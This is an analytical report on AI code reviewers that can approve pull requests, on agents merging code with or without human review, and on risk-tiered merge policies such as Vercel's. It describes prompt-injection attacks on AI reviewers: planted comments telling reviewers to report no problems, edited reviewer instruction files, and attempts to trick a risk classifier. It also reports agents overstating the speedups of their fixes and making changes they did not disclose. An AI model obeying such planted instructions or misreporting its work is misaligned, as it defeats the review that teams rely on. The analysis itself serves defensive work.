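This danger was hard to see from the workflow's listed permissions. The workflow couldn't push code, and the publishing credentials belonged to a different workflow, which made the nightly releases. But the two workflows were not fully isolated from each other, and a team that reads only the permissions in each workflow file could easily miss a connection like this.

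Keeping Anthropic's default setting for who can start the Action would have kept strangers out. Requiring approval before workflows run on pull requests wouldn't have helped, because this workflow was triggered by issues and was already on the default branch. Rizwan concludes that giving an agent shell access while it processes text from the public amounts to giving that access to every GitHub user.

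Both the agent's access and the maintainers' handling of the weakness contributed to the unauthorised release. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had reported the weakness on 1 January, but the maintainers didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. They removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing their credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The unauthorised release came eight days later.

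Cline has since replaced all its publishing credentials and stopped using long-lived tokens for npm. Each new version includes a record of the commit and workflow run that produced it, so users can check its origin. The maintainers now test whether an old credential still works instead of trusting a dashboard. They have not restored the AI bug-report workflow, and say that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access.

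## Approval of a pull request by an AI reviewer

The argument that a required approval keeps a coding agent a tool assumes that a person gives the approval. Until September 2026, GitHub's AI reviewer could comment on the £50 delivery fix but not approve it. Now an administrator can let the reviewer approve changes, and in November Anthropic launched a product that approves changes under a policy the team writes. With either in place, a branch can require an approval for every change and still accept changes that no person has approved.

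### What counts as an approval

An approval is a favourable review that the platform records and a merge rule counts. On GitHub, reviewers can also request changes or comment without giving a verdict. If an AI reviewer comments that a change is correct and safe to merge, the comment does not count as an approval unless the reviewer submits it as an approving review from an eligible account. Even then, merging is a separate step.

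Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. GitHub says this assessment doesn't count towards merge requirements. If an administrator turns approvals on, Copilot can also submit an approval that does count. The team then no longer needs a person to agree with Copilot's assessment, even though that assessment may be no more accurate than before.

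AI comments can also block a merge. Anthropic's Code Review publishes a count of its findings by severity, and Anthropic says a team can make merging depend on that count. This doesn't supply an approval that the branch requires.

### Why the requester's approval doesn't count

When a developer asks Copilot cloud agent for a fix and then approves the resulting pull request, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval toward the number the repository requires. If the repository requires one approval, another reviewer must still approve the pull request.

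GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. A developer could easily get around this by asking Copilot to write a change and then approving it, which would let one person get any change into the main branch. To prevent this, GitHub in effect treats the developer who requested the change as an author.

Requiring approval from a colleague instead of the developer who asked for the fix protects the independence of the review more than its quality. The developer may know best what the fix should do, and the colleague may approve it without reading it. The rule also has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals.

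Copilot's new ability to approve pull requests could undo some of this protection. GitHub's announcement mentions no exception for pull requests that Copilot cloud agent wrote. If there is none, a developer could ask Copilot to write a fix, and Copilot's reviewer could supply the one required approval, even though the developer's own approval wouldn't count.

A team that wants a second person involved therefore has to require it in its rules. Anthropic's guide warns that requiring a set number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's review as one of them. It advises teams to require approval from code owners, give every file an owner, make sure the owners are people, and keep the owners' credentials away from agents.

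A newer GitHub setting can require approval from a named team for changes to chosen files. One example in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) requires two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication. If that team contains only people, Copilot's approval can't replace theirs.

### How AI reviewers gained the power to approve

On 9 March 2026, Anthropic launched Code Review, which sends several agents to look for bugs in a pull request, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that an average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. It also stated that Code Review does not approve pull requests, because approval is "still a human call". According to Anthropic's documentation from August, the tool's findings still neither approved nor blocked a pull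 request.

On 1 September, GitHub began letting Copilot's reviews count as required approvals. Administrators can control this for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository. GitHub says new commits cancel Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's", but they cancel a human's approval only if the team has turned on dismissal of stale approvals.

Smaller companies sell similar features. cubic can approve pull requests that its reviewer rates as low-risk and free of issues, and it has a "shadow mode" for testing this before it submits real approvals. Greptile approves changes that get its top review score and fall within a risk limit. It withholds approval if new commits arrive after the review starts, but it can still approve when a person's request for changes is unresolved. The repository's rules may still block the merge in that case.

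Anthropic launched Claude Ship on 23 November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), it combines Code Review with two new agents. PR Steward fixes failing checks, merge conflicts and problems reviewers raise, but cannot approve or merge changes. Claude Approvals reads a policy file in the repository and approves the changes it allows. The policy can use Code Review's findings or the team's plain-language descriptions of changes that need human review.

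| Product | Can it approve? | How a team turns this on | Limits and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Review | No | An owner of the organisation's Claude account enables reviews and selects repositories | Team and Enterprise plans |
| Copilot code review | Yes, but off by default | Administrators allow it | Public preview on paid Copilot plans; repository administrators can restrict approvals to chosen file paths |
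| Claude Approvals | Yes, if the policy allows | A policy file on the default branch of a connected repository; administrators can disable the feature | Beta; Team and Enterprise plans; GitHub only; unavailable with Zero Data Retention, Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, or customer-managed encryption keys |

Anthropic recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in observe-only mode, in which it reports the decisions it would make but approves nothing. The company warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

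The Tech Portal, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that a change can go from pull request to merged code without human intervention if auto-merge is enabled and a suitable policy is in place. In that setup, no person decides whether to merge the individual change, so the agent that wrote it is not acting as a person's tool in the merge.

A policy that requires human approval may also not require a second person. *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026), an article written with AI assistance, reports that teams can choose whether a change's author counts towards the human approvals their policy requires. If so, a team could let the developer who prompted Claude be the only person who approves the result. Any separate approvals that GitHub requires would still apply.

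### The case for AI approval

The case for these products is that people can't read all the code agents write, that human reviewers miss many defects anyway, that models catch enough of them, and that a policy can send risky changes to people. In *The End of Code Review*, a position paper with no new experiments, Monperrus (2026) argues on similar grounds for ending mandatory human review of most changes. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person.

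The point about volume is hard to dispute. Monperrus cites research finding that developers at large organisations spent 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. If agents produce much more code and developers spend the same hours reviewing it, either the queue grows or each review gets shorter. Anthropic says its own code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year, and that customers told it many pull requests were being skimmed rather than read carefully.

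Reviewing agents' code may also take more discussion. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

A shortage of reviewers doesn't by itself justify AI approval. A team could accept fewer changes, as projects that cap pull requests do, or use AI comments to help the people who approve changes work faster. Monperrus would reply that the queue keeps growing as long as every change waits for a person. That is true if the team's goal is to merge everything its agents can produce, but the team can choose a different goal.

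Monperrus bases his account of human reviewers' mistakes partly on *Code reviews do not find bugs*, a 2015 paper about Microsoft. He takes from it that reviewers are good at spotting surface problems but unreliable at finding deep logical errors. He adds that reviews of agents' code become rubber stamps because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. This is plausible, but he cites the same 2015 paper for it, and that paper predates coding agents.

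The research Monperrus cites also found that much of the value of review comes from sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers gave feedback on understanding, testing and knowledge transfer, which AI reviewers did not. Monperrus answers that agents can write an explanation whenever a developer wants one. He accepts that teams may lose informal conversations, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace them.

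If a team's human reviewers approve most pull requests within seconds, replacing them with a model may lose very little. But if they regularly stop bad changes, the team needs evidence that the model would stop those changes too.

### How much a model catches

Monperrus points to SWE-bench, a benchmark on which the best agents resolve more than 80% of real problems reported in Python projects. Because each problem has already been described to the agent, the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent can notice problems that nobody has mentioned, as a reviewer must.

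Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a more relevant experiment. Anthropic collected 21 logic bugs, cases where software breaks a rule it should follow, from four established open-source projects. It gave its models the faulty source code without the fix. A bug counted as found if a model produced an input on which the faulty and fixed versions behaved differently. Each model had three attempts per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per attempt.

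Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models may have found some of them from memory, because they recalled most of the older bugs when Anthropic asked about them without showing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five.

These results are impressive because all 21 bugs had originally got past the projects' own checks. The tests also found 316 other bugs in the old versions, 127 of which Anthropic was still reporting to the maintainers. But the benchmark contains only bugs that people had missed, so it can't show how often a model would miss bugs that people catch, which a team needs to know if it removes the human reviewer.

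Mythos 5 did much better when Anthropic told it which rule the code should follow, finding 20 of the 21 bugs. In the delivery fix, for example, a reviewer can only see that the test for "greater than 50" is wrong if it knows that the shop promised free delivery at exactly £50. Anthropic's guide therefore has its reviewer compare changes with the team's written specification and plan. In the guide's example, the reviewer would not have spotted that a page requests data too often if the plan had not stated a limit.

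Evidence from ordinary reviews is less encouraging. *The End of Code Review?* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises c-CRAB, a benchmark from the National University of Singapore on which review agents together handled only about 40% of real review tasks. The benchmark dates from March, and Anthropic's tests suggest that models can improve quickly, so the figure may already be too low.

Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. VentureBeat notes that busy developers may ignore a bad finding instead of marking it, which would leave it out of the count. Even an accurate figure would cover only false alarms. It would not measure how often the reviewer finds nothing wrong with a bad change, which matters most for approval.

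Fixing what a reviewer finds can also create new problems. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), four Claude models repaired security flaws in AI-written Python code. One version of the process reduced automated scanner warnings by 9 to 54%, depending on the model, but repairs introduced new vulnerabilities in 15 to 22% of cases. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a test where one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third made corrections. The reviewer flagged real issues, but the average score didn't change significantly. If PR Steward repairs a pull request, the approval should therefore cover the repaired version.

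### Merge rates after AI-only review

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests from a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. Their main comparison covers pull requests that received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 127 of the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on (45.20%), and 804 of the 1,176 that only people had commented on (68.37%). The researchers conclude that AI reviewers should support people rather than replace them.

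That may be good advice, but a merge rate doesn't measure the quality of a review. The rate falls when a reviewer finds a serious flaw and the author abandons the change, and it rises when a careless reviewer approves everything.

The two groups of pull requests may also have differed before review. People may comment mainly on changes they want, leaving those that interest nobody with only automatic comments. About 20% of the AI-only group was still open, compared with 10% of the human-only group, which fits this explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish causation.

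They also tried to measure how useful the AI comments were, using keywords for problems such as crashes and security flaws. Of the 98 AI-only pull requests that were closed without merging, 60.2% had fewer than about a third of their comments pass this test. They blame these noisy comments for much of the abandonment. But they didn't apply the test to the AI-only pull requests that were merged, whose comments may have been just as noisy.

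The study also does not test AI approval, since none of the pull requests with only AI reviewers had an approval. Its "code review agents" include security scanners, and GitHub's scanner accounted for 36 of the 98 closed pull requests, more than any other reviewer. A fair test would randomly assign similar changes to a person or an AI reviewer with the power to approve, then count the defects that reached users.

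### Sending the risky changes to people

If AI reviewers miss some defects, a policy can require human review of changes where a missed defect would do the most damage. Willison reports that the Claude Code team still reviews critical changes manually and relies more on automated review for the product's "outer layers".

The simplest policies use the files changed to decide which pull requests an AI reviewer may approve. A team can let Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to payment code, and anyone can check which files a pull request touches. But the files are only a rough guide to the risk. For example, cubic lists small configuration edits among the changes that may not need human review, yet such an edit could raise an online shop's free-delivery threshold from £50 to £500. A change that touches only tests can also be dangerous if the test job has access to a publishing key.

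A policy in ordinary language can make finer distinctions, but a model has to apply it. If the model misunderstands what a change does, it may miss a bug and also decide that no person needs to look. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for one of its services. Code Review caught the problem, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it. The example supports AI review, but it also shows how hard it is to tell in advance which changes are risky.

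The team must also control who can edit the policy. Greptile reads its policy from the branch that would receive the change, as GitHub does with CODEOWNERS, so a pull request that loosens the rules affects only later pull requests. Claude Approvals starts working once a policy file is on the default branch, unless an administrator has disabled the feature. A sensible team would require a person to approve any change to the policy file.

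### Shared blind spots and planted instructions

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of serious bugs. If their misses are unrelated, about 9% of those bugs will get past both. If they always miss the same bugs, 30% will get past both, and the second review adds nothing. A writer and a reviewer can also share blind spots, and with Claude Ship, Claude can write, review, repair and approve the same change.

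Monperrus accepts that models from the same family may share blind spots. He suggests requiring agreement from several independent agents, possibly based on different models, and using specialised models for security.

How much a different model would help as the reviewer is unclear. For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave identical prompts to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Nine of the 17 kinds of vulnerability they identified appeared in code from all three. This suggests that different models make similar mistakes when writing code, but not that they overlook the same ones when reviewing it. Kahn and Hastings used Claude Code to find the vulnerabilities, so a model from another company could recognise at least these.

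An AI reviewer can also follow instructions written in the code it reviews, a weakness known as prompt injection. Someone could add a comment to the delivery code saying that the payments team has already checked the file and that reviewers should report no problems. A human colleague would probably find this odd, but a model might follow it. Monperrus calls this a new kind of weakness with no complete defence. The danger is greatest in public projects, where strangers can submit code.

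A pull request may be able to change the instructions its AI reviewer follows. According to one version of GitHub's documentation, Copilot's reviewer uses the instruction files on the branch under review, so that teams can test new instructions before merging them. This is convenient when the reviewer only comments. If it can also approve, an agent could submit a faulty tax calculation together with an innocent-looking instruction to focus on readability, and the reviewer might approve the pull request without noticing the fault. A team can reduce this risk by not letting Copilot approve pull requests that change its instructions.

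### Who answers for the change

When an AI-approved change harms customers, nobody can point to a colleague who approved it. Monperrus acknowledges that legal and organisational rules often assume a named person made the decision. He would keep human approval where the law requires it, and move ethical questions, such as whether a new feature invades users' privacy, to the planning stage and to monitoring after release. Moving these questions to planning works only if someone asks them there. At present, the reviewer may be the first person other than the author to see that a change collects more data.

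Requiring a person to click "approve" doesn't solve the problem either. Photoroom, a photo-editing company, argues in an essay that an engineer who can only approve work at the end is responsible for it without having had control over it. By then the code exists, and rejecting it feels like slowing everyone down. Photoroom also doubts that customers or regulators will accept "the workflow" as an answer when they ask who is responsible for a system failure.

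Chung and Hassan distinguish between endorsing a change and being accountable for it. Following this distinction, a team could use AI approval and still name a person accountable for each part of the product, including the policy on which changes reach it without review. That person would need the authority to tighten the policy or switch AI approval off, and enough time to check a sample of the changes that get through.

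## Who merges agents' pull requests in public repositories

If GitHub shows that a developer's account merged the £50 delivery fix, the developer may have read the fix before merging it or merged it unread, or an agent may have merged it using the developer's token. GitHub's record would look the same in each case. A merge by a bot's account can also mislead, because a developer may have read the fix and left the bot to merge it once the tests passed.

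Researchers can easily look up which account merged a pull request. They have more trouble finding out whether anyone reviewed the change first, since people can read code without leaving a comment, and even more trouble finding out who decided to merge it.

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents produced on GitHub. The studies below mainly use AIDev's pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars, which users give to projects they like.

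### Merges by bots

Chung and Hassan took 33,600 pull requests from AIDev and kept the 29,585 that were recorded as merged or closed. These pull requests came from Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and Codex produced 70.5% of them.

They classified each pull request by its initiator, the account behind the first commit, and its approver, the account that merged it. A developer who merges without submitting a review therefore still counts as the approver. The initiator can be a human or an agent, and the approver can be a human, an agent, or no one if the pull request never merges, which gives six combinations.

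Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests from Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while human accounts started at least 95.6% of those from Codex and Claude Code. Human accounts performed nearly all the merges, whoever started the pull request. Bots performed only 54 (0.24%), of which 14 were for pull requests started by an agent and 40 for those started by a human account. The merging bot was often a general automation bot, such as github-actions[bot], rather than the coding agent.

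Chung and Hassan then traced the history of all 54. In 33 cases a person had completed a review before the bot merged the change, so the bot was probably carrying out that person's decision. The bot merged the other 21 with no recorded review.

Even those 21 merges may not have been an agent's decision. Someone may have turned on auto-merge, waived branch protection once or set up a script that merges whatever passes the tests. Any of these can leave the same record as a merge that an agent chose to make. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 as an upper bound on the merges that agents themselves authorised, which is 0.07% of the pull requests they studied, or about 0.09% of the merges.

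With such a script, neither a person nor an agent decides on each merge. These merges should be counted as ones that no person decided on, but not as ones that agents authorised.

### Agents that use people's accounts

The upper bound holds only if agents always merge under bot accounts. Chung and Hassan classified an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot, or if its name contained "bot", "copilot", "devin", "cursor", "codex", "openai" or "claude". They classified every other account as human.

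The study reports an error rate of 0.36% and says that every error mislabels a person as an agent. But it checked its classification against GitHub's own account labels, which describe the account and not whoever is using it. If a local agent merges the delivery fix with a developer's token, GitHub labels the account as a user and the account name doesn't suggest an agent, so the study would count the merge among the roughly 22,500 it attributes to people.

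The figures for who started the work can miss agents that act through a person's account. AIDev includes all 20,857 Codex pull requests because Codex produced them, yet the study counts people as the initiators of nearly all of them. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, a study of agents' attempts to speed up software, explain that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person who runs them. If the commits also carry that person's name, the classification treats the agent's work as the person's.

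So agents authorised at most 21 merges through bots' accounts in the study, which gives no upper bound for merges they authorised through people's accounts. Manji's case study of a startup, where agents worked through the technical lead's account, shows that such merges happen, but a study of one private company can't show how common they are in public projects.

The hidden number was probably small when these pull requests were opened, because most coding agents didn't offer to merge by default. Chung and Hassan put 94% of their data in the second and third quarters of 2025, although their quarterly figures add up to about 92%. The data predate Copilot's Agent Merge feature and the AI approvals that GitHub began counting in September 2026. The study is good evidence of how people used agents in mid-2025, but not of whether they still do the merging themselves.

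### How often anyone reviewed the change

The same data are much less reassuring about review. According to Chung and Hassan, 76.5% of Codex's pull requests were merged directly, with no recorded review. That is about 16,000 merges, or roughly 70% of all the merges in the study. Bots can have performed at most a few dozen of them, and human accounts performed the rest.

Other agents' work went through review more often. About 90% of Copilot's pull requests reached the review stage, compared with just over half of Cursor's and Devin's. The Copilot figure leaves out many of the busiest pull requests, because data collection stopped after 30 events for each one and often missed the outcome.

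These differences may have more to do with the repositories than with the agents. In a separate analysis of 34 repositories that used both tools whose agents start the work and tools whose users start it, Chung and Hassan found that part of the pattern reversed. Branch protection could explain this, but they couldn't check because GitHub shows a repository's protection rules only to people with administrator access.

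*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents from the AIDev dataset. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and about 23% had comments only from AI reviewers. People took part in reviewing the other 15.9%. These figures include pull requests that projects rejected or left open, so they don't measure how many merged pull requests lacked a review.

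They also overstate the lack of review. If a colleague approves the delivery fix without writing anything, Duma and colleagues count it as unreviewed, because they could not tell a silent approval from no review.

However, a comment that just said "thanks" or "LGTM" ("looks good to me") counted as taking part, and so did an instruction to an agent. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. A developer can tell an agent to fix a formatting error without considering whether the shop should charge for delivery on an order of exactly £50.

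In those same repositories, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. The near-equal rates suggest that some projects don't record much human review of any pull requests, though Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

### Approval in five repositories

Agents' and people's pull requests did differ in approval, which is a stricter test than a comment. Qi and colleagues compared all the pull requests opened between January and June 2025 in five repositories that received many from both agents and people. Agents, almost always Devin, opened 1,059, and people opened 953. In the table, "another account" means any account except the one that opened the pull request.

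| Outcome | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Another account reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Another account approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among those with approval | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among those without approval | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Once another account had approved a pull request, whether an agent or a person had written it made little difference to merging. The large gap was among pull requests without approval. People could merge their own work, and authors performed 88% of the unapproved merges of people's code. Devin works from a bot account and generally needed someone else to merge its code. In these projects, Devin was under tighter control than human contributors, at least over merging.

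The averages combine projects with opposite habits. At Airbyte, which makes software for moving data between systems, another account approved 72 of 169 pull requests from agents but only 17 of 162 from people, because people usually merged their own work without asking for approval. At crewAI, a project for building teams of AI agents, another account approved 31 of 283 pull requests from agents and 205 of 284 from people.

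At crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated some results in the prompt for a language model. Nobody approved the deletion, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

Two minutes after Devin's version opened, a maintainer's account posted a comment that began "This review was made by a crew of AI Agents". The same account posted such comments on 220 of the 283 pull requests that agents opened at crewAI. On 162 of those 220, no other account except Devin's commented. The 89% in the table includes these comments, so it overstates how often a person looked at a pull request. A study that relied on account names to tell people from bots would count these comments as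 human review.

### Amplifying's samples from 2026

More recent figures come from Amplifying, which ranks coding agents by their public work on GitHub. Amplifying's *Autonomy* reports that 55.7% of 230 merged pull requests in a sample from 7 May to 5 June 2026 had a human reviewer. In Amplifying's later sample of 268 merged pull requests, from 16 July to 14 August, the share was 45.5%. Both samples include only repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars, because people often merge their own work in small personal projects.

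These numbers do not establish a decline. Even with random sampling, each would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the mix of agents changed. ZCode, whose rate was 13.3%, appears only in the later table, where Amplifying withheld Jules's rate because its sample came from too few repositories. Rates for individual agents moved in both directions, with Claude Code's rising from 33.3% to 44.4% and Cursor's falling from 87.5% to 70.7%.

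Neither number estimates the share of all agents' merges that people review. Amplifying samples at most 120 pull requests per agent, even though some agents open far more than others. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts about 514,000 pull requests a week from Claude Code and fewer than 8,000 from Devin. A change in how a few Devin users work could therefore shift the overall rate as much as a change among Claude Code's far more numerous users.

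Amplifying's *Methodology* counts a pull request as human-reviewed only if an account that is neither its author nor a bot appears as a reviewer. Copilot's cloud agent opens pull requests from its own account, so the developer who asked for the work can count as the reviewer. If Claude Code opens one from the developer's account, the developer is the author, and their own review doesn't count. This may help explain why Copilot's human-review rate was 79.5% in the later sample, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Devin also has its own account and its rate was 32%.

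Amplifying names no authors for this work and keeps its exact search queries private, so outsiders can't repeat the sampling. In its August report for buyers and investors, it also claims that "most merged agent work still passes a human" beside a figure of 45.5%, which is less than half. The samples are reasonable evidence that many agents' changes were still being merged without a second person's review in mid-2026, but they are too rough to support anything more precise.

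### When a person merges without a review

People who run an agent from their own account can usually merge its work themselves, and often do so quickly. Qi and colleagues identified 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Of the attempts that were merged, the person running the agent merged 81% for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. Of 306 such merges, 209 came within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment from a person.

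The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio on web pages, used Codex to write code that stored a sound's frequency data, so that zooming in wouldn't require calculating it again. The owner merged the 19-line pull request four minutes after opening it, with no review or comment. But the new code never recorded which sound the stored data belonged to, so it still repeated the calculation whenever it drew from decoded audio.

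A person merged this change with no recorded review. Four minutes is long enough to read 19 lines, so the owner may still have read them all and missed the mistake. GitHub doesn't prompt people who merge their own pull requests to confirm whether they have read them.

Small teams may have nobody else to approve an agent's pull request. If a project has a single active maintainer, requiring a colleague's approval would stop work. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that repositories with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agents' pull requests over three months. A few heavy users pushed up that average, and the median repository of any size had only one or two.

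The third premise of the argument that required approval keeps an agent a tool is that a person decides whether to approve. If the owner of wavesurfer.js chose to merge the change, then Codex was tool-like for that merge. Where a branch requires no separate approval, the decision to merge is the only approval, so the premise can be true even if nobody has read the change.

That makes the premise easier to satisfy but much less useful as a safeguard. In repositories that had merged more than about 91% of their pull requests from other agents, people accepted 96% of Codex's performance fixes, and 97% of those merges had no review from another account. Each merge may still have been a separate decision, but the results would have been much the same if the owners had adopted a policy of merging whatever Codex produced, which would not count as deciding on each one.

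It isn't possible to tell from public records whether the premise is true either. The records are consistent with people deciding on nearly every merge, and with agents deciding on an unknown number through people's accounts. To tell which is true, a researcher would need to know which credentials each agent holds and see the team's own logs of what its agents did.

### What happened after the merge

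If skipping review let in a lot of bad code, we would expect more reverts. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from AIDev, including 4,027 written by people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that projects reverted the agent's work less often than people's.

| Who wrote the change | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio against people |
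|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% | – |

Only Codex's and Devin's revert rates differed clearly from people's. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as Copilot's, which is surprising because Codex's work got the least review. Kraishan had review records for 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of Copilot's.

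The comparison doesn't show that review is pointless, because developers may give Codex simpler jobs and may look over its work before they open the pull request. The comparison also mixes different projects. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories, which held only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests, so at least 8,000 of Codex's merges must have been in other repositories. Those projects may revert pull requests less often, whoever wrote them.

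The measure of reverts is also indirect. Kraishan searched the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, looking for signs of a revert. This search could count a revert of someone else's change to the same file. It would miss faulty code that a developer rewrote without mentioning a revert, and faults that nobody has noticed. Projects that merge without review may also be slower to notice faults.

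Qi and colleagues tested 30 merged performance fixes by building the software as it was before and after each change and comparing the speed of the two versions. Eighteen fixes sped up the software as much as the agent had claimed, three helped less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or slowed it down. The researchers chose fixes that were practical to run, so the proportions may not hold for agents' work in general.

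They also found that 14 of the 30 fixes changed the software's behavior in ways the pull request hadn't mentioned. One sped up lookups in a Java library, but the new search could miss an item if a program had added items in descending order. The project later fixed the fault. If the developers corrected the search without reverting the merge, the merge would still count as a success when measured by reverts.

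## Companies that let agents merge without a human reviewer

Developers in public repositories often merge agents' work with no recorded review, and outsiders can't tell whether they were following a policy or just in a hurry. Some companies have adopted policies that let agents merge some changes without human review, and have published the results. These risk-tiered merge policies sort changes by risk and require a person's approval only for some tiers.

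In the online shop, one change might alter the colour of the banner that advertises free delivery, while another corrects the rule for orders of exactly £50. A team could let an AI reviewer approve the banner but require a colleague to approve the delivery rule, where a mistake would charge customers the wrong amount. If the team removed review altogether, both changes would merge as soon as the tests passed. A tiered policy is safer than that, but only if changes are sorted correctly, because a payment change wrongly placed in the banner's tier would merge without a human reviewing it.

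Vercel, Intercom, Anthropic and Honeycomb have published the most detail about their experience, and all their figures are self-reported. Vercel and Anthropic also sell the products they used, which gives them a reason to report good results.

### How Vercel sorts changes

Vercel, a web hosting company, keeps its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, dashboards and internal tools in one large repository. The repository gets more than 400 pull requests a week, and each used to need a person's approval. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) reports that pull requests took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. Reviewers approved more than half of them without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

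Phamous and colleagues say review has two purposes, agreeing on what to build and confirming that it works. They argue that most changes to a mature product need only the second, and that AI can handle it well. Vercel therefore has Google's Gemini model read the title, description and changed lines of every pull request and label the request high or low risk.

| Kind of change | Who approves it |
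|---|---|
| High risk: authentication, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure | A person |
| Low risk: appearance, tests, documentation, restructured code, features that are switched off | Vercel's agent, though the developer can still ask for a human review |
| Any change to 100 or more files, or to files protected by code owners | A person, whatever the model's label |
| Any change from an untrusted author, such as a first-time contributor | A person, whatever the model's label |

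The model must quote lines from the change before it gives a label, so that the label depends on the code and not just on the title. If it finds no evidence of risk, it labels the change "low". Vercel tuned the model to err towards "high", because a missed danger does more harm than an unnecessary review. The model still labels only 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. The rest can merge without a human reviewer unless one of the fixed rules applies. Engineers can dispute a label by clicking a link, and Vercel adds the model's mistakes to its tests.

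An author could also plant instructions in the code to get a "low" label. To make this harder, Vercel removes invisible characters from the text, gives the model no tools and accepts only two answers from it. If the model fails or returns anything else, a person reviews the change. The point of such an attack would be to get a high-risk change labelled as low-risk, so Phamous and colleagues seem too optimistic when they say the worst result of a successful attack would be the approval of one low-risk pull request.

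### What Vercel measured

Vercel introduced the policy in three phases. First, the model labelled pull requests without affecting them, while the team spent about three weeks improving its prompt. Next, Vercel's agent posted each label with its reasons so that engineers could challenge them. In the third phase, the agent started approving low-risk changes. Vercel had decided in advance to stop if reverts exceeded three times their usual rate of 1.7%, if rollbacks (returning production to an earlier version) exceeded 7.2 a week, or if engineers turned against the policy.

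Of 1,184 low-risk pull requests at Vercel, 671 skipped human review and 513 were reviewed by a human anyway. The company later reverted two of the reviewed changes and none of the unreviewed ones.

This is reassuring, but two reverts are too few for a useful comparison. Even if review made no difference, both would fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. The groups may also have differed, since engineers could ask for a review when a change worried them. The low revert rate among unreviewed changes is the stronger finding, and Vercel calculates that the true rate is probably no higher than 0.6%.

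Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of them to a change its agent had approved. The only rollback that involved an incident came from a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had labelled it high-risk, but a person approved and merged it.

The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Engineers merged more in the evenings and at weekends, when they previously had to wait for a colleague. Pull requests per active author rose from 2.6 to 3.8 a week.

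Phamous and colleagues hoped that reviewers would also spend more time on risky changes. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns in 27.2% of reviews of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, although the agent's warning comments may have prompted some of these. But they still rubber-stamped 11.9% of high-risk changes, only slightly less than the earlier 12.4%, so some reviewers apparently rush even when they have fewer changes to read.

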